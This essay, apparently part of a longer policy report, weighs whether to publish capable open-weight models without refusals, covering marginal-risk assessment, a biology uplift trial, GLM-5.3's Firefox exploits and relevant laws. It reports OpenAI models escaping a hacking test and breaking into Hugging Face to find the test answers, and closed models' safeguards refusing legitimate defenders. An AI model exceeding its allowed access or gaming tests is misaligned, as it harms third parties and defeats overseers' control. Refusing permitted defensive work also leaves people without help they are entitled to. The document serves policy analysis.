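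Worst-case testing has not become routine. CAISI kept GLM-5.2's trained refusals in place for all its tests, including its tests of ability. This made little difference on the exploit tasks, since the model never refused, but CAISI did not measure how much further training might have added to the model's ability. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers of open-weight models respond to warning signs at a lower level of ability than closed developers do, because no outside safeguard will reduce the risk later.

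## The dispute over releasing capable models without refusals

Developers can't yet make refusals last once a model's weights are public, so anyone who publishes a capable model must expect others to release versions without refusals. Supporters of open release think its benefits outweigh that risk, and some see models without refusals as good in themselves. Opponents think models with some abilities are too dangerous to publish. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants more open American models, while Anthropic's, Dario Amodei, favours caution, according to *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk as Open-Model Fight Escalates* (2026). Both positions suit the executives' companies, since Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models and Anthropic competes with those models.

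### The case for release

In *Uncensored Models*, Hartford argues that a model running on someone's own computer should do what its owner wants, as a car or a knife does, and that the owner is responsible for the results. Hartford also argues that refusals reflect American culture and get in the way of legal uses, such as writing a novel with a murderer in it, and that people who want to give a model their own rules need a version without somebody else's. But Hartford accepts that it is "unarguably a good thing" for a popular public service to resist answering dangerous questions.

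Ownership is a good reason to let people change a model they already have, but a weaker reason for a developer to publish a particular model, because the victims of a cyberattack never agreed to the risk. Holding users responsible afterwards also works badly when nobody can identify them. The ownership argument is strongest for fiction and politics, where needless refusals are a nuisance and unwise answers seldom hurt anyone else.

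Outside researchers also need model weights for several kinds of work on safety and on how models function internally, according to *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024). Closed developers regularly retire old models, which prevents others from repeating experiments, and their filters can block legitimate studies, such as simulations of how people behave online. Even AISI, which warns about the risks of open weights, uses them in some of its safety research.

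A critic can reply that much of this research would work equally well on older or weaker models. That is fair for general research but less convincing for studies of the newest abilities, which outsiders can't examine in models that lack them. Weights alone are also not enough to answer some questions, such as how bias in the training data affects a model, because developers rarely publish the data.

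Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, thinks the clearest argument for open models is preventing a mass concentration of power. Without open models, a few closed developers would decide what everyone's assistant may say, and they could raise prices or cut off customers. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, accused the leading closed developers of wanting the government to "eliminate their open source competition", according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

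Open weights spread this power only partly. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that open weights will reduce concentration in the markets for chips and computing, and few individuals can run the largest models. The main beneficiaries are other companies, universities and governments. That is still a large group, and its members would be better off controlling their own models than relying on promises from two or three suppliers.

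### When Hugging Face needed a model that wouldn't refuse

In July 2026 an intruder broke into Hugging Face, the company that runs the main website for sharing downloadable models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that an autonomous AI agent carried out the whole attack, leaving a log of more than 17,000 events. Staff first tried to analyze the log with closed frontier models. They had to submit the attacker's commands and code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker.

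The staff then ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on their own servers. It helped them reconstruct the attack in hours instead of days. None of the stolen credentials in the log left the company's systems.

Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI (2026) revealed that two of its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, had carried out the intrusion. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability with reduced refusals and without its usual filters. The models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test.

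Supporters of release can fairly say that closed models did the damage and an open one helped repair it. But the staff needed a model that would read attack logs, and a closed model could do that if its developer loosened restrictions for verified defenders. OpenAI has a programme for this, but added Hugging Face to it only after the attack.

Approved access helps only organisations that arrange it in advance, and they would still have to send sensitive data to another company. Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines before an incident, but adds that its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". GLM-5.2 was good enough for the job, so Hugging Face's experience supports publishing models of that level more than publishing the strongest model available.

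Sacks argued more broadly that American models shouldn't refuse tasks that Chinese models readily handle. Sacks cited a developer's claim that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused. *when guardrails go wrong* also criticises the refusals in the Hugging Face case but supports keeping refusals for clearly criminal requests. If closed developers follow Sacks's advice, each open release will weaken refusals on closed services too, although their providers could still monitor and ban customers.

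### The case against release

A developer can't take back a published model, and a test on the day of release can't show how dangerous it may become, because further training may increase its abilities. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai made GLM-5.3 entirely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2. The score on ExploitBench rose from 24.4 per cent for GLM-5.2 to 54.4 per cent for GLM-5.3 in about two months. GLM-5.2's weights were already public, so another well-equipped group could in principle have done something similar.

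Permanence also benefits a hospital or laboratory that builds on the model, but that does nothing to reduce the risk of misuse.

Opponents also object that developers can't monitor private copies. Kapoor and colleagues reply that monitoring may not catch much misuse, because attackers and defenders both search software for flaws and their requests look alike. The blocked requests from Hugging Face illustrate the same problem. Monitoring still has some value, because a provider can connect many suspicious requests from one account and close the account, which nobody can do with a private copy.

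The most serious objection is that each gain in ability reaches every attacker. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic judge that GLM-5.3 significantly increases what malicious hackers can do, though they acknowledge that it also helps defenders. In their tests on Google's Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Anthropic's Mythos, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. Criminals were already interested in the previous version, GLM-5.2. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) quotes a security consultant who had seen people on Russian-language forums discussing how easily its safeguards could be bypassed.

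Tom's Hardware replies that running GLM-5.3 at a workable speed takes enormous computing power. This limits casual use of the full model, but Z.ai also published GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller version with 320 billion parameters. In *a year to fix security*, jyn argues that almost anyone with some savings can run Flash day and night. Compressed to four bits per parameter, its weights would take up 160 gigabytes, the combined memory of five high-end gaming graphics cards. The surrounding software needs additional memory, but a small criminal group could afford such a machine. "Every attacker" is therefore an exaggeration, but less of one than the full model's size suggests.

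### The marginal-risk test

An open model that gives dangerous answers may add little danger if the same answers are already easy to find. The harm a release adds beyond what existing tools and information allow is its marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for assessing it:

1. Name the threat, the likely attackers and their resources.
2. Establish how much of this harm already happens without open models.
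3. List the existing defences, such as spam filters or laws.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, compared with existing technology or with closed models.
5. Ask how easily society could defend against the added risk.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" (2024) set out steps for assessing marginal risk, meaning the risk that open models add beyond existing technology. It applied the steps to seven earlier studies and found six of them incomplete. Its own analysis rated the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws. It rated the risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open image generators had made these much easier to produce and the defences were poor.

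Marginal risk can't settle whether to release a model, because the framework doesn't weigh benefits against harms and covers only the dangers that somebody has thought of. It also works badly for a series of releases. If ten developers each publish a model slightly stronger than the last, each model adds little to what was already available, but together they may add a great deal. OpenAI's finding that other open models already matched gpt-oss on most biology tests was a good reason to think that releasing gpt-oss would do little harm, but it doesn't show that the whole series of releases did little harm.

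### A biology trial with 153 novices

In biology, the best evidence comes from people working in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people with very little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that model how a laboratory produces a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly gave half of them access to the internet and frontier models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, while the others had the internet without language models.

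| Completed | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| the core sequence of three tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| the cell-growing task, counting only regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The percentages for the core sequence represent four people out of 77 and five out of 76, which is no clear difference, but people with models got further in most of the tasks. Hong and colleagues combined the data and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

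The trial makes the right comparison for marginal risk because it measures how much models help beyond what the internet already provides. It also ran with the companies' safety classifiers switched off, which brings it closer to the conditions of someone running a downloaded model privately. Since open-weight models usually trail closed ones by months, the trial gives some reassurance about publishing models as capable as the closed models of mid-2025.

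It offers much less reassurance about later models, for several reasons:

- **Few successes.** So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Before it began, experts and skilled forecasters had expected 27 per cent of people with models to finish, and 12 per cent of the others.
- **Errors that may disappear.** The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and materials. Newer models and specialised biology tools may make fewer such mistakes.
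- **Inexperienced users.** Participants had four hours of training in using the models. Trained biologists can spot a wrong answer, and habitual users may get more from a model.

The researchers also supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and didn't require participants to combine the tasks into one project. A real attempt would be harder, so the low completion rates probably overstate what novices could do alone. Even so, Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

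### Security fixes turned into attacks

@IT notes in its summary of RedMonk's analysis that software attacks face fewer practical barriers than biological weapons do. An attacker needs no laboratory, and a program can check whether an attack works.

The strongest public evidence so far about an open-weight model comes from the October 2026 study mentioned earlier. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to turn Firefox fixes that users had not yet received into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026) adds that each attack took the model 12 to 48 hours. A similar attempt on Chrome failed after the researchers spent about $100,000.

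Under the marginal-risk steps, the threat is an attacker who strikes before users receive an update, and that threat already existed. Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) quotes a researcher whose team saw an attacker build a working exploit nine hours after a critical flaw was disclosed. GLM-5.3 was slower than that, so its main effect is to make a scarce skill easier to obtain. It also adds to what other open models can do. On a second Anthropic test it succeeded 4 per cent of the time, close to Mythos at 6 per cent, while Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash never succeeded.

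All six attacks used one previously unknown flaw, which Mozilla closed on 27 October after the researchers warned it, so attacks on later releases may not cost the same. Software makers can defend against such attacks by delivering fixes sooner after publishing them. The failure on Chrome suggests that well-protected software can still resist attacks, at least from this model.

Even with these limits, the low rating from 2024 no longer looks reliable. Kapoor and colleagues assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, that they would invest in using them, and that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. The Hugging Face case shows how the first assumption can fail.

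The evidence also goes out of date quickly. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that the alarm may exceed the threat, because Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome in government tests in July. But GLM-5.3, released the following month, had much less reassuring results in Anthropic's tests and on Firefox.

### The lag as time to prepare

AISI describes the lag as preparation time. Defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. The useful time, *P*, is shorter than the lag:

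$$P = L - A - F$$

Here *L* is the lag, *A* is how long a defender waits for access to the closed model, and *F* is the time needed to find the flaws, fix them and get the fixes installed. The table uses invented numbers, in months.

| Lag | Wait for access | Time to find, fix and install | Time to spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| 8 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 8 | 0 | 12 | −4 |

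If the lag doubles from four months to eight, a defender who has immediate access and needs two months has six months to spare instead of two. A defender who needs a year still finishes too late.

Mozilla is close to the best case for defenders because it had early access to Claude Mythos Preview, employs expert staff and can send updates directly to users. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. In *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), Mozilla credits both better models and better techniques for using them. Fasano and colleagues report that defenders found more than 10,000 flaws across all the organisations with access.

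GLM-5.3 could still attack Firefox releases from September and October. A head start helps defenders fix old flaws, but software keeps changing, and every new fix can reveal a weakness to attackers. Once a capable open model is available, defenders always have to deliver fixes quickly.

Most organisations also had no early access to Mythos Preview. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that in late June, when GLM-5.2 was already public, the American government was still debating how to release Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Withholding a closed model keeps it from attackers, but if it is withheld until an open model matches it, ordinary defenders get their first strong tool on the same day as everyone else.

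Slow fixes are the larger problem. Experts told Axios to expect a gap of two to three years between attackers automating their work and defenders seeing the gains. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, is more hopeful, saying that systems that stop one attack can help stop millions more. According to The Next Web, Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated because a hospital can't change tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. Papadatos has the better argument for hospitals, but Delangue's is more plausible for large online services that can update all their systems at once.

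### Delays and thresholds

Some developers and researchers look for a compromise between publishing everything and publishing nothing. One is staged release, in which a developer gives the model to trusted testers before publishing the weights. Axios reports that Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3, giving selected security partners access in controlled environments. The two-week delay was long enough to find some urgent problems but far too short for most organisations to install fixes. OpenAI and Anthropic instead require organisations to register to use their models with the strongest hacking abilities, and have no date for ending that requirement.

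Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, propose that developers should have to provide evidence that a model is safe enough before each step towards openness. But the proposal needs a common standard, because under voluntary rules one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous.

A threshold can make release decisions more predictable, but its effect depends on what developers compare the model with. Tse and colleagues would reserve the most intensive testing, outside audits and monitoring for open releases that are more capable than the best closed models. This fits the idea of marginal risk, but a model that is always four months behind would never meet that threshold, however dangerous it became. GLM-5.3, for example, scored below the best closed models on ExploitBench but could still attack Firefox.

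An absolute threshold avoids this problem. Examples include Papadatos's rule that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities" and OpenAI's use of its "High" level when it tested gpt-oss. Such a rule works best if all the leading developers follow it. Once one of them has published a model above the threshold, another developer prevents little additional harm by holding back a similar model.

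### What the laws require

The European Union's AI Act exempts developers who publish model weights under a free and open-source licence from some documentation duties. The exemption does not cover models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk, which it presumes above 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute. Developers of those models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, whether the weights are open or closed.

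The compute threshold could miss capable open models. Kimi K2.5 probably fell below it, though the European Commission can also classify a model as posing systemic risk on other grounds. Developers can't easily monitor open models after release, so the EU's voluntary code of practice, from July 2025, instead encourages safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to those who build on the model, according to Özcan and colleagues.

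California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The largest developers must publish a safety framework, and all covered developers must report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties on large developers but requires reports within 72 hours. Neither law bans open release as such. Since no Chinese model was thought to have reached 10²⁶ FLOP by autumn 2026, California's law probably didn't apply to the Chinese developers of the strongest downloadable models.

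The American government's voluntary framework has a similar gap. The Next Web reports that it provides for cyber-risk reviews of certain closed models but doesn't cover open ones. China's domestic rules apply to both open and closed models but focus on political content and social stability. In 2026, therefore, developers still mostly decided for themselves whether to publish a dangerous open model.

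### Facts and values

Some of the dispute is about facts that better evidence could settle. The two sides disagree about how much a particular model adds to an attacker's abilities, whether defenders gain as much, how quickly users install fixes, and how often a closed provider's safeguards stop a determined person. Repeating the biology trial with 2026 models would help, as would comparing attackers' costs with and without open models.

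The two papers also disagree about what to do until that evidence exists. Kapoor and colleagues stress that incomplete studies don't demonstrate added risk, and ask for more research. Özcan and colleagues argue that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake. Both papers accept that the evidence is incomplete, so they largely disagree about whether developers must prove safety or critics must prove danger.

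People also weigh the same harms differently. In *Thoughts on AI safety*, Willison (2023) thought it inherently wrong for a few giant companies to control the technology, but also asked, "What if I'm wrong?" Someone who shares that concern about power might still agree to withhold one dangerous ability if evidence showed that publishing it mostly helped attackers. But no trial result could refute Hartford's claim that owners should decide what their computers do.
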